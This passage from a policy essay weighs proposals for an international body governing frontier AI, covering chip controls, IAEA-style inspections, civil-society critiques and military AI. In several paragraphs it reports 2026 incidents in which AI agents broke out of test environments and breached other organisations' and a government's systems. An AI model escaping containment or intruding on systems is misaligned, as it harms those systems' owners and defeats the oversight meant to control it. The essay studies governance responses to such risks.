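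Of the four proposed institutions, only the Governance Organization would clearly be a central body with regulatory authority. Ho and colleagues did not insist on any of the four. They allowed that existing organisations might take on the functions, that some of the institutions might merge, and that another grouping might work better. The paper presents a set of options and gives about as much space to their drawbacks as to their designs, though it is often useful to supporters of a single agency.

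Some of the precedents come from fields very unlike AI. The IPCC, the precedent for the Commission, had 234 scientists from 66 states and some 14,000 papers to draw on for its recent climate assessment. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin in 2023, and experts disagreed about whether an extinction risk existed at all. Ho and colleagues thought a Commission was worth trying in most circumstances, but suspected that a smaller, less official scientific panel might keep up with AI better.

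The precedents for the Governance Organization differ in how much they intrude on states. Under the Paris Agreement, states report on themselves. ICAO and FATF, which sets standards against money laundering, check whether a country has adopted the right regulations and sometimes whether it enforces them. The IAEA inspects facilities. Ho and colleagues put the detection and inspection of large data centres at the intrusive end, and expected states to find consensus harder as oversight became more intrusive.

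The small number of developers would help an agency like the IAEA more than one like ICAO. An agency like the IAEA would visit the few sites where companies train models, while one like ICAO would examine governments, possibly nearly two hundred of them, including those of countries that might host a developer later.

Ho and colleagues also explain how rules made by a few states could spread to others. Many countries follow FATF's standards without being full members because they think doing so is in their interest. A Governance Organization could offer its members access to advanced models, perhaps through the Collaborative, or to computing power. Its members could also refuse to import AI from countries it had not certified, much as states keep out flights from places without ICAO certification.

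The aviation comparison is attractive but limited, because an international airline can't operate without foreign airports. An AI company with a huge home market could survive losing some foreign customers. The threat of losing them would be weakest against the United States and China, which have the largest home markets among the countries that matter most.

### The warning on scope

Ho and colleagues listed scope among the Governance Organization's main challenges. Billions of people already use AI every day, which was not true of nuclear technology or aviation. They wanted the organisation to focus on advanced systems that pose significant global risks and leave ordinary tools alone. But they expected the line to be hard to draw and even harder to maintain, because models at the frontier a year earlier were "now both outdated and widely available".

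If last year's model is outdated, the organisation must keep revising its definition, but if the model is also widely available, that may not be enough. Suppose the organisation strictly controlled a model last year because it could help someone attack a power grid. The model can still do that this year, and far more people have it. If strict control was justified last year, the organisation has now lost control of a real danger, but if the model is harmless enough to leave alone now, the organisation may have been too strict from the start.

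The one way out of this dilemma is that power grid owners may have used the year to repair the weaknesses the model could exploit, which would have reduced the danger. Much of the best case for a narrow body depends on that possibility.

### What has to stay scarce

Belfield's proposals resemble those of Ho and colleagues, but he asks more directly what would make anyone comply, and answers that it is access to advanced chips. Each of the four institutions he describes depends on something being scarce.

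#### Domestic regulation

Governments would start with domestic rules requiring companies to notify them of planned frontier training runs, describe their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and share the results of safety tests. Each duty could become stricter over time. Notification might become a risk assessment and later a requirement for prior approval, like the one for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Regulators might eventually decide whether a company could release a model.

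Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and higher levels are needed against a foreign state. A government could punish a company that refused to cooperate by keeping it from accumulating chips. This works only if chips are scarce enough for the punishment to hurt and developers are few enough for a regulator to follow each of them.

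#### An agency like the IAEA

An International AI Agency would then align the domestic systems and monitor them. Like the IAEA, it would both spread the technology's benefits and guard against its dangers. Belfield proposes that it grow out of the network of safety institutes. The institutes would first evaluate frontier models, then agree on safeguards through the series of international AI summits, then monitor compliance, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. How inspections would work is a separate technical question, but the design depends on large data centres remaining few, conspicuous and necessary.

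#### A treaty on chips

The third institution is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could not import the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. Parties would first give each chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry. Later they would trace chips from owner to owner, carry out random audits and build controls into the hardware.

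Using chip scarcity to draw countries into an agreement is the most demanding use of scarcity, because it works only if a country outside the agreement cannot make comparable chips or buy them from another non-member. China, the second most important member, would lose its incentive to take part if its drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors succeeded.

#### A joint project

Finally, the United States, its allies and their companies could train frontier models together in well-protected facilities. They would start with a pilot, increase the investment if it worked, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. This requires money and electricity to be so scarce that companies would rather join than compete. Belfield expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. He also calls it less adversarial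 than the alternatives. That claim is harder to accept, because China would see it as a very large American programme with more participants.

Belfield presents the scheme as gradual and says it may take years or decades. He assumes that more computing power will continue to produce better models. He says his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if that stopped being true, if electricity proved difficult to concentrate in one place, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

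### Whether the market or the technology keeps the number small

The obvious objection is that the small number of developers reflects market conditions, namely the current price of chips, investors' willingness to spend billions and the head start of a few companies. Nobody has found a way to build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, but a better algorithm can replace a good deal of computing power. Ho and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years and $100,000 in six. Even if the estimate is far too high, the number of organisations able to train a model at today's frontier would keep growing.

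One of supporters' three replies is that the frontier moves as well. Last year's model becomes cheap, but this year's costs more than ever, so few companies remain at the frontier. Belfield wants the compute threshold to rise over time for this reason. A rising threshold could keep the body's mandate small, but, like the Bletchley definition, it drops older models whether or not they are still dangerous, so the body can't keep covering the same dangers while overseeing only a few companies.

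Another reply is that governments can keep the number small. Export controls on chips already do some of this, and Belfield's treaty would do more. But then the agreement has to produce the scarcity it depends on, against the interests of every country and company that would like to buy chips. A hospital system may want the same chips as a weapons laboratory, and Ho and colleagues warn that controlling inputs involves significant trade-offs when the technology has so many peaceful uses.

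The best reply is to accept this objection and give the body a more modest aim. Dangerous abilities appear first in the models of a few developers and reach others later, so a body that supervises those developers can use the time in between to prepare. Ho and colleagues suggest that their Collaborative could give experts a head start in studying new threats, repair vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and detect disinformation. They think this would be especially useful if falling costs let more people train dangerous models.

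On this account, a narrow body ensures that somebody examines each new ability before it spreads, but doesn't keep dangerous AI in a few hands permanently. This fits the preference of some contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* for defining the frontier by novelty. The value of the interval before an ability spreads depends on its length and on the danger. A software company may repair a flaw in weeks, while a country may need years to prepare for a new pathogen. An organisation that takes decades to build would miss many such intervals, so this reply supports creating a modest body soon over a complete one later.

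### The considerations of 2020 with a smaller object

Some of the conclusions that Cihon and colleagues drew from their six considerations change a good deal if the central body governs only a few developers and large training runs.

Narrowing the object to frontier AI weakens the trade-off between breadth and depth more than any other objection to a central body. A frontier agreement might still need weaker terms to keep the United States in, as the Paris Agreement did, but it can start without most other countries. Cihon and colleagues had made an exception for a critical mass of states that might start with particular topics, and frontier AI looks like such a case.

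The exception has drawbacks, however. Ho and colleagues expect like-minded countries to form "governance clubs", which decide more easily but may find it harder to recruit other countries later. A club without China would also leave out one of the few members it needs. According to figures in The Korea Times, China has three times the European Union's computing capacity.

A narrower object weakens the objection that a central body would be too slow, at least for a first agreement. Fewer governments would have to agree, and they could begin with the safety institutes they already have. Some rules are also in place. According to the same article, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds beyond which a model needs extra caution, although they share no benchmark. But the pace of the technology also leaves less time to reach an agreement. Ho and colleagues observe that international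 standard-setting is slow even when it goes well, and suggest that the organisation work with faster expert bodies. A treaty that took three years to negotiate, as the Kyoto Protocol did, would apply to models several generations later than the ones its negotiators had in mind.

Narrowing the object to frontier AI worsens brittleness, which Cihon and colleagues paired with slowness. Lobbyists for five to ten companies could focus on one body, which would depend on those companies for access to models and for much of its expertise. Inspectors who later wanted to work in the field would have few other potential employers. The narrow mandate is also brittle because any of the changes Belfield lists could put the danger outside it. An organisation whose founding treaty mentions large training runs would need its members' consent to cover small models or new training methods, while one with authority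 over AI as a whole would not.

The narrower object only partly supports the argument that centralisation brings political power. A body that could cut off the supply of chips would have a stronger sanction than most international organisations, but it could use that sanction only as long as the states supplying the chips agreed. The IAEA also relies on states for sanctions. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), it can inspect facilities and report violations to the UN Security Council. After Iran's secret nuclear programme came to light in 2002, states had to impose the sanctions.

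A narrower scope strengthens the efficiency argument for a central body but weakens the participation argument. A narrow body would be cheap to run and could put scarce specialists in one office. But poorer states would still have to follow the rest of AI policy elsewhere, and without frontier developers they would have little to bargain with. A partial remedy is a board like the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members. Thirteen hold their seats because of their nuclear capability, and a conference of all member states elects the other 22 for two-year terms. A similar board for AI could guarantee seats to the leading countries and still leave them in the minority, though it is doubtful that the United States would accept that.

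Forum shopping would become harder for developers if chips went only to certified countries, because a data centre anywhere else would have no chips. But it might also become easier, because with so few companies, each has a large say in which forum governments take seriously. States could also argue that a project is not frontier AI and belongs under a less strict organisation.

A single body for frontier AI would improve policy coordination within that field but worsen it where the field borders others. It could settle how to count training compute, so that the same threshold covered the same models everywhere. However, its decisions would also affect matters that belong to health regulators, labour organisations and the WTO. The import bans that Ho and colleagues mention, for example, are trade measures of the kind that environmental negotiators avoid for fear of the WTO.

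Narrowing the object to frontier AI therefore mainly addresses the objections about reaching an agreement. It does less to help an existing organisation keep its mandate current, keep its staff independent and stay on good terms with neighbouring organisations. Supporters can fairly say that a body must be created before it can deteriorate, and that in 2020 creating one seemed harder than maintaining it.

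### A smaller request in 2026

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) makes the historical argument that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The article appeared in TIME in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace of development. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

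The two precedents support different kinds of institution. Nuclear controls rely on a scarce material that inspectors can track. An infectious disease needs no scarce input and can emerge anywhere, so every country has to watch for outbreaks and report them. Frontier AI resembles the nuclear case as long as a dangerous model requires an enormous training run, but it resembles the disease case once such models circulate. Chemical weapons fall in between. The OPCW carries out rigorous inspections, as Belfield notes, in an industry with far more companies than frontier AI. This suggests that having few parties to inspect helps an inspectorate but isn't necessary for one to exist.

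Other authors have narrowed the object further without asking for a central body. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit only superintelligence, which he describes as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. He would leave other AI development alone and begin with bilateral agreements. His object is very small because nothing in it exists yet, but a regulator would still need some measurable sign that a project was approaching superintelligence.

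The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has proposed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. As GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* describes it, states would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and a collective response, within a light framework that avoids heavy regulation. Both proposals show that a narrow object can equally be used to argue that no strong organisation is needed.

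The clearest request for an international body came on 13 October 2026 and concerned a much smaller task. Several organisations had disclosed that their AI models had broken out of poorly isolated test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In response, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The scientists came from 34 countries, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

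The letter makes three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should adopt reliable containment immediately and initially keep the models disconnected from the internet. Governments and experts should help establish an international body to standardise good practice for models that need more access, and to record containment failures. Organisations should have to report such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

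Press accounts described the proposed body as one for containment standards and incident reports. The letter's signatories also want it to standardise approaches to alignment, the work of making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions. But the body would not license training runs, control chips or decide which models a company may release, and the signatories give it no inspectors or sanctions.

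The signatories also define the object differently from Belfield. Their letter mentions neither a compute threshold nor the size of the developer. Their definition would cover a small model that could break into computer systems, as well as a company that only deployed or tested such a model. The number of organisations covered could be far larger than ten, and it would grow as capable models spread. The proposal therefore relies little on frontier AI having few developers and costly inputs. It is manageable because the task is small, and a fall in the cost of training would weaken it less than it would weaken a treaty on chips.

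Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, compared the proposed body to air accident investigation, from which the whole industry learns. He said countries can report incidents together without adopting a single system of regulation, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). This makes the proposal easier for states to accept. It also means the body would need national governments to write the "must" in its reporting rule into law, because the letter binds nobody.

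Even this modest plan met some resistance. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter appeared that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. His diagnosis is less damaging to the proposal than it sounds, because the letter allows that the incidents can be seen as lapses in ordinary security practice, and a register of failures is useful to engineers whether or not they believe in an existential risk. Making the body smaller does less to answer Virkkunen's objection, since a government that trusts its own law may see no need for an international body of any size.

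## The case that the narrower object leaves out too much

A body for frontier AI would be manageable largely because it could ignore most of what people do with AI. Critics answer that most of the harm comes from those other uses, and that this harm drops off the agenda when governments agree to discuss frontier models alone. Few of them deny that frontier models can be dangerous, and at least one also wants an international agency for frontier AI.

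### The 2020 list under a frontier mandate

The table below lists seven of the AI issues that Cihon and colleagues thought could benefit from international cooperation. The marks are rough judgements of how much of each issue a central body would deal with if it had authority to test general-purpose models above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, set safety standards for their developers and delay a release.

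| Issue | Frontier mandate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | Covers in part | Tests can reveal hacking skill in a new model, but fraud with older models or cloned voices continues |
| Cyberwarfare | Covers in part | The same tests apply, but the body has no authority over a state's own attacks |
| Autonomous weapons | Misses | A small specialised model can recognise and track a target |
| Health | Misses | Diagnostic software is mostly specialised, and a test for dangerous capabilities does not measure the quality of medical advice |
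| Vehicles and drones | Misses | The danger depends on the machine, its sensors and local traffic |
| Surveillance and data use | Misses | Face recognition needs no frontier model, and the harm depends on who uses it |
| Labour automation | Misses | Frontier models may do the work, but employers decide whom to replace |

The body would partly cover two issues and miss five. The list is somewhat unfair to it, however. It leaves out high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Cihon and colleagues also named and which would be the body's central concern. It also leaves out biological weapons, which they did not name but which were one of the main dangers Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. Counting issues also gives them equal weight, although one engineered pandemic could do more harm than a great many unfair hiring programs. Even so, a body that examined every large training run perfectly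 would learn almost nothing about the five issues it misses.

### Harm that needs no frontier model

On the day the Bletchley summit opened, Amnesty International UK published a statement by Damini Satija, head of Amnesty's Algorithmic Accountability Lab. A week earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had promoted AI tools to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". Satija objected that he had neglected research showing discrimination and frequent misuse in such systems. A program that ranks benefit claimants by suspicion can be a small statistical model trained on one agency's records. Such a model would fall far below every compute threshold in use, and an evaluator checking whether it could help someone make a nerve agent would not detect discrimination.

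More than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Amnesty International and Mozilla, had made a similar complaint two days before in an open letter to Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes their examples: people fired by an algorithm, unfairly profiled by lenders based on identity or postcode, or subjected to biometric surveillance or discredited predictive policing. The signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems.

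The critics included twelve of the organisations and researchers that took part in the summit. They signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. They pointed to software that sets workers' pay, decides who receives social benefits, identifies migrants and influences medical diagnoses, and said a decade of evidence already documented the harms of existing systems. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, and to add independent testing, legal liability and penalties where those laws fell short.

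The signatories also argued that a society without institutions for today's problems would be unprepared for later ones. Kemp and colleagues had given much the same reason in 2019 for governing near-term and long-term problems together. This argument is better than the complaint about speculation because a supporter of frontier regulation can accept it. A regulator that has never made a bank explain a refused loan will probably struggle to make an AI company explain a failed safety test.

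The complaint that frontier risks are speculative is weaker now than it was in 2023. In September 2026 Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, told the UN Security Council that OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environment and breached his company's systems. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* also reports the Australian prime minister's statement that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government website in June. Risks that the signatories called remote in 2023 had partly materialized by 2026. Their claim that ordinary systems were already hurting people was true whether or not frontier risks were remote.

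The British government had anticipated the criticism when it left such harms to other forums and domestic policy. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, likewise attributes the summit's precise scope to the existence of other forums, which mostly dealt with other aspects of AI. The government added in its chair's statement that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms were "not mutually exclusive". The government's reply is a good one for benefit fraud, because the claimant, the agency and the software are usually in one country, whose parliament can change the rules and whose courts can order compensation.

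The reply depends on national law covering the harm. The British government cited its white paper on AI regulation as the domestic process for these risks. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, answered that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes", Infosecurity Magazine reported. If the summit's host had no new rules to offer, countries with weaker courts and no AI regulator had even less to offer people harmed by AI.

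Supporters of a frontier body also argue that narrowing the object gave up nothing, because states had never come close to founding a body for all of AI. That is true of a regulator, but states did agree to something weaker in 2025, when the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the technology's opportunities as well as its risks. The Bletchley critics also mainly asked for national regulation and a place in the discussion, both of which were available in 2023, rather than for a body covering all of AI.

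The critics need to show that attention to frontier AI came at the expense of other work. Cihon and colleagues warned in 2020 that a push for centralisation could dilute scarce political attention and draw discussion away from bodies with more experience. An academic whose reaction the University of Oxford published thought the summit's narrow definition of safety effectively ignored ten years of research and practical solutions. There is little evidence that regulation was also neglected. In the week of the summit, President Biden's executive order encouraged the American competition authority to consider rules for AI markets, and the European Union was completing a law that covers hiring, credit and policing.

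### Whether general-purpose models are a sensible thing to regulate

Critics of the Bletchley scope wanted governments to regulate other systems as well. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that a general-purpose model is usually the wrong target for regulation.

Task-specific and general-purpose AI differ in how developers build them. Developers train a task-specific system on examples with known answers so that it can predict one outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. They train a general-purpose model to fill in missing parts of its data, and in the process it forms an internal representation that people can use for tasks it was not trained to do. The model remains general-purpose even if a bank adapts it to score loans. The distinction is technically sound, but it does not cleanly separate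 harms, because both kinds of system can reject the same borrower.

Task-specific systems for hiring, credit and tenant screening all help someone decide about a person. Legislators can therefore give them common rules on discrimination and explanation, as Colorado did in 2024. General-purpose models have no such common function. The same model may write a children's story that is unsuitable for its readers, a legal draft that reveals a client's secrets and code that contains a security flaw. A rule that applies to the model in all three cases has to leave out everything that makes each one risky. It can cover only technical properties, such as compute or size, and Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

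Many proposals for a frontier body treat large training runs as the coherent set of issues that Cihon and colleagues wanted for a central regime. Wang and colleagues' reasoning implies that automated decisions about people are the more coherent subject. That would not show that these decisions need an international body, since most of them take effect inside one country.

Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can test a general-purpose model properly before release. An evaluator can test a loan-scoring system by comparing its predictions with the known outcomes of past loans set aside for the test, and another evaluator with the same data can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single task to score, so evaluators use collections of questions that often have little to do with actual use, and the results change with the wording of a request or with later training. Wang and colleagues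 therefore criticise SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have made developers judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm.

This is a serious objection, because testing before release would be one of a frontier body's main tools, but it applies more to some test results than others. If an evaluator gets a model to break into a protected computer, the model has that ability whatever its later users do, but if the evaluator fails, another user with a better method may still succeed. Tests can therefore justify holding a model back more easily than certifying it as safe.

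The remaining two differences that Wang and colleagues describe are weaker objections to a narrow body. The first is that general-purpose AI raises problems of copyright, defamation and chemical or biological weapons, each with its own experts and legal traditions. They warn against forcing these problems into a single framework, which counts more against a comprehensive organisation than against a specialised one. The second difference concerns responsibility, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product, making it hard for a court to separate their contributions. The original developer often could not have foreseen the harm, and the law does not usually blame a telephone maker for a crime planned by telephone. But Wang and colleagues do not want to exempt the developers, who are few, have great market power and keep control of the core system.

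They accept rules based on technical properties such as compute if rules on uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. Nuclear safety is one of their examples, because compensation after a meltdown comes too late. They think the risk of catastrophe from general-purpose AI can justify such rules too. A frontier body could meet these conditions if it confined itself to biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, but not if it claimed to make AI safe in general.

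Even for biological weapons, supervising models addresses only part of the danger. Wang and colleagues describe a chain from a harmful intention to an idea, to data such as a pathogen's genome, and then to a live organism that someone must grow, test and disperse. A model helps most with the early stages. The later stages need materials and laboratories, and governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and inspect facilities. A central body for frontier AI would have none of these powers unless its founders gave it some authority over biology.

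### Military AI

Military AI was on the 2020 list of issues for international cooperation, but many AI rules exclude it. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. In describing what the Bletchley summit should address, the UK government mentioned misuse "by non-state actors" but did not mention armies. It named the Council of Europe among the forums working on risks outside the summit's agenda, but the Council's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, also leaves out national defence.

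Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, made the complaint after the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, where participants committed to a network of safety institutes. It called military applications the "elephant in the room" and gave Lavender as its example. According to press reports, the Israeli army used this program in Gaza to mark suspected militants as possible targets. The army has disputed this account. Software that ranks people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group can be a fairly ordinary classifier, so a body that governs only frontier AI would have no reason to examine it.

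The reply about national law fails almost completely for military AI, because national AI laws often exempt the armed forces and the people killed by targeting errors usually live in another country. International humanitarian law applies to attacks with any weapon, but it provides no inspectors for software, and talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were already slow in 2020.

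The reply about feasibility is stronger. The states that already oppose limits on autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare would probably refuse a treaty on frontier AI that also covered their armed forces, so supporters can reasonably prefer a body that leaves out military AI to no body at all.

Excluding military AI would also weaken the body's work on frontier models. A company can sell the same general-purpose model to an army and to a school. If inspectors could examine the civilian version but not the classified one, they would know least about the users with the greatest means to do harm. A government could also avoid inspection by describing a training run as military, and its rivals would have to take its word for it.

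Finland and Norway ran into this difficulty in September 2026, when their leaders launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian account of a Politico story, lists autonomous killer robots, biological weapons and cyberattacks as the three main dangers behind the initiative. The call's central demands are mandatory tests before deployment, shared reports of serious incidents and an international institution to set standards. These would do little about a weapon that depends on a small model and never enters the market.

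### Work, inequality and access

AI starts to affect work when an employer decides to use it, perhaps years after a company trained the model. The model that puts people out of work may be an old, cheap one rather than a frontier model. Before the Bletchley summit, Kate Bell, assistant general secretary of the TUC, said that AI was already influencing how people work, who gets hired and who gets fired, and that unions had no proper representation there.

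Three years later the same subjects were missing from a more powerful forum, the UN Security Council. France convened a Council briefing on AI on 23 September 2026, during the annual meeting of the General Assembly. Besides Delangue, the invited speakers were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI.

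Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the OECD, criticised the briefing in IPS Journal in October 2026. Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry. Apart from member states' representatives, no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke. Ramos pointed out that the Council could have invited the scientific panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

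The briefing's subjects bothered Ramos as much as its speakers. It left out the social and economic consequences of AI, which she thinks can be as serious as losing control of AI agents. She lists discrimination by algorithms, unequal access to computing power and capital, harm to young people's mental health and violence against women online. She blames the omission partly on the Council's mandate, which covers only peace and security. Many members also said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. The British government recommended this division of labour in 2023, but Ramos fears it leaves nobody in charge.

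Yet Ramos's criticism is about emphasis, since she thinks states should build a frontier agency but have it consider a wider range of harms. She wrote that the Council should have considered the Finnish and Norwegian initiative, including its proposal for an international institution. Twenty-two political leaders had endorsed the initiative at its launch, but the United States, China, Britain and France had not, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The initiative's statement is not binding and does not create an agency. Ramos wanted it to go further, with mandatory registers of risks and an emergency mechanism.

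She would do this partly by having its evaluators consider the effects of AI on people, and the objection of Wang and colleagues applies to this part of her proposal. Evaluators can try to find out whether a model can write malicious software, but they can't learn from the model how many clerks an insurance company will dismiss after buying it, or whether a lonely teenager will talk to it all night. To find that out, the agency would have to study how people use the model in offices and homes, and it would lose much of the simplicity that made a narrow mandate attractive.

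The reply that national law can handle the problem is mostly right about employment. Parliaments decide the rules on dismissal, retraining and unemployment pay, and what suits Germany may not suit Kenya. The reply is weaker on inequality between countries, because a country that loses tax revenue when multinational companies move their profits elsewhere can't replace it with a better labour law. Ramos gives the example of the 15 per cent minimum corporate tax, which states agreed through the OECD in 2021 because no country could easily stop these profit transfers on its own. Ramos writes that the effort unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States.

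The tax agreement is an awkward precedent for Ramos, because it shows that a broad economic bargain is possible but also that one powerful government can undo it. The United States did not support a narrower body either. At the briefing Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulator and said, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." Ramos takes his objection as a reason to give the new body its own technical expertise. Her model is the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, under which a technical body assesses each country and the members approve its findings by consensus minus one, so a single government cannot block them.

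Access is a different problem, because no domestic law can provide chips that a country can't afford or buy. Frontier proposals give access some attention. Ho and colleagues included an institution to share advanced models, and the Finnish and Norwegian statement asks governments to ensure that every region has "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). These measures would help a health ministry judge a foreign model, but its clinics would still need the computers and connections to run one.

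### Companies and the choice of subject

The signatories of the 2023 open letter observed that the corporations building frontier systems were the ones "who now seek to shape the rules". The history of the term "frontier" gives them some support. Infosecurity Magazine traced it to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper of July 2023, and attributed it to OpenAI, although the company's staff wrote the paper with people from outside the company. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

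Read literally, this definition covers no existing model, not even those the four companies were then selling. Andrew Strait, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. The British government's definition was better because it also included models that match the most advanced ones. But the government kept the term, and in September 2023 it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

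The guest list also made critics suspicious. The government limited the summit to about 100 participants and held four events beforehand for other groups. The signatories of the communiqué wrote that only a small subset of civil society had been invited. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, a commentary on the summit, adds that participants from outside government learned of their invitations a month or less in advance, while a British visa took three weeks on average. People from poorer countries, who also had to find money for the journey, were the least likely to be able to attend. CSIS views the government's choices more favorably, noting that the countries represented every region and income group.

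Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told ministers and company executives on the summit's second day that people without a direct financial interest in the outcome should lead the discussion (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). She welcomed the companies' promise to let others test models before release, but said it would remain fragile until legislators made it law. She also asked what would happen to systems already on the market. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues similarly argued that debate over capabilities and testing at the 2023 meetings took up attention that should have gone to who decides which systems get built and who benefits from them.

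None of this proves that the companies chose the subject to escape regulation. Amodei's requests to the Security Council would bind his own company, and a licence of the kind Bengio wanted would burden the largest developers most. Regulators also need information that only the developers have. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that some of the biggest AI companies joined governments and researchers on 9 November 2026 in a new pledge to test the most powerful models and share warnings of serious incidents. It made sense to include the companies because they would do much of that work. But a company can sincerely support rules on biological weapons and still prefer a meeting on that subject to one on wages or market power.

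Critics and supporters of a frontier body disagree most about market power. Belfield wants a central body partly because five to ten companies are few enough to supervise. Kak regards that small number as a harm in itself. She told the summit that the pursuit of ever larger models increased demand for resources that a few firms control, such as Nvidia's chips and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. She said that relying on so few suppliers created single points of failure for the financial system.

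Supporters can answer that a safety body can leave monopolies to competition authorities, but competition policy and safety policy may conflict. A successful competition authority would increase the number of developers the central body had to watch. Licences and safety tests would cost a newcomer proportionately more than an established company, and certification of chip imports could prevent a country's first large developer from starting. If states wrote such rules into a treaty, a national competition authority would have little power to change them.

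## The case for a narrow body inside a wider set of institutions

Most supporters of a frontier body do not expect it to govern everything important about AI, and most of its critics do not want one organisation to govern the rest. A third view is therefore possible, in which states centralise the work on frontier models and leave other uses of AI to the institutions nearest to them, such as health regulators, labour organisations and competition authorities. Much of the governance of those other uses is already shifting to such institutions. A commentator for the Council on Foreign Relations expects AI governance to emerge wherever organisations use the technology, for example in banks' credit systems, pharmaceutical laboratories and city governments.

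The arrangement needs a principle for deciding which tasks belong at the international level, and a legal link between the narrow body and the surrounding institutions. Critics would also find it more attractive if the body could take on more work later.

### Choosing what to internationalise

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for choosing which policy areas states should govern together. It examines nine areas and assesses how strongly four factors give states a reason to govern each one jointly. Its 17 authors include Maas, who took part in the 2020 debate, and Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation.

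The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same four factors. Cross-border externalities are harms that occur outside the country where a developer built the system. Regulatory arbitrage occurs when companies relocate to avoid strict rules. Uneven capacity means some governments are much less able to regulate AI than others. The last factor is interoperability, because incompatible national standards can divide markets or make safety measures less effective. In an example from *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI governance, one country classifies a system as low risk and another classifies it as high risk, so the developer has to pay for two assessments.

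Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international work in five areas: oversight of compute providers (companies that rent out computing power), content provenance (ways to show where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring, and protocols for managing risk. They found lower or mixed benefits in data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation.

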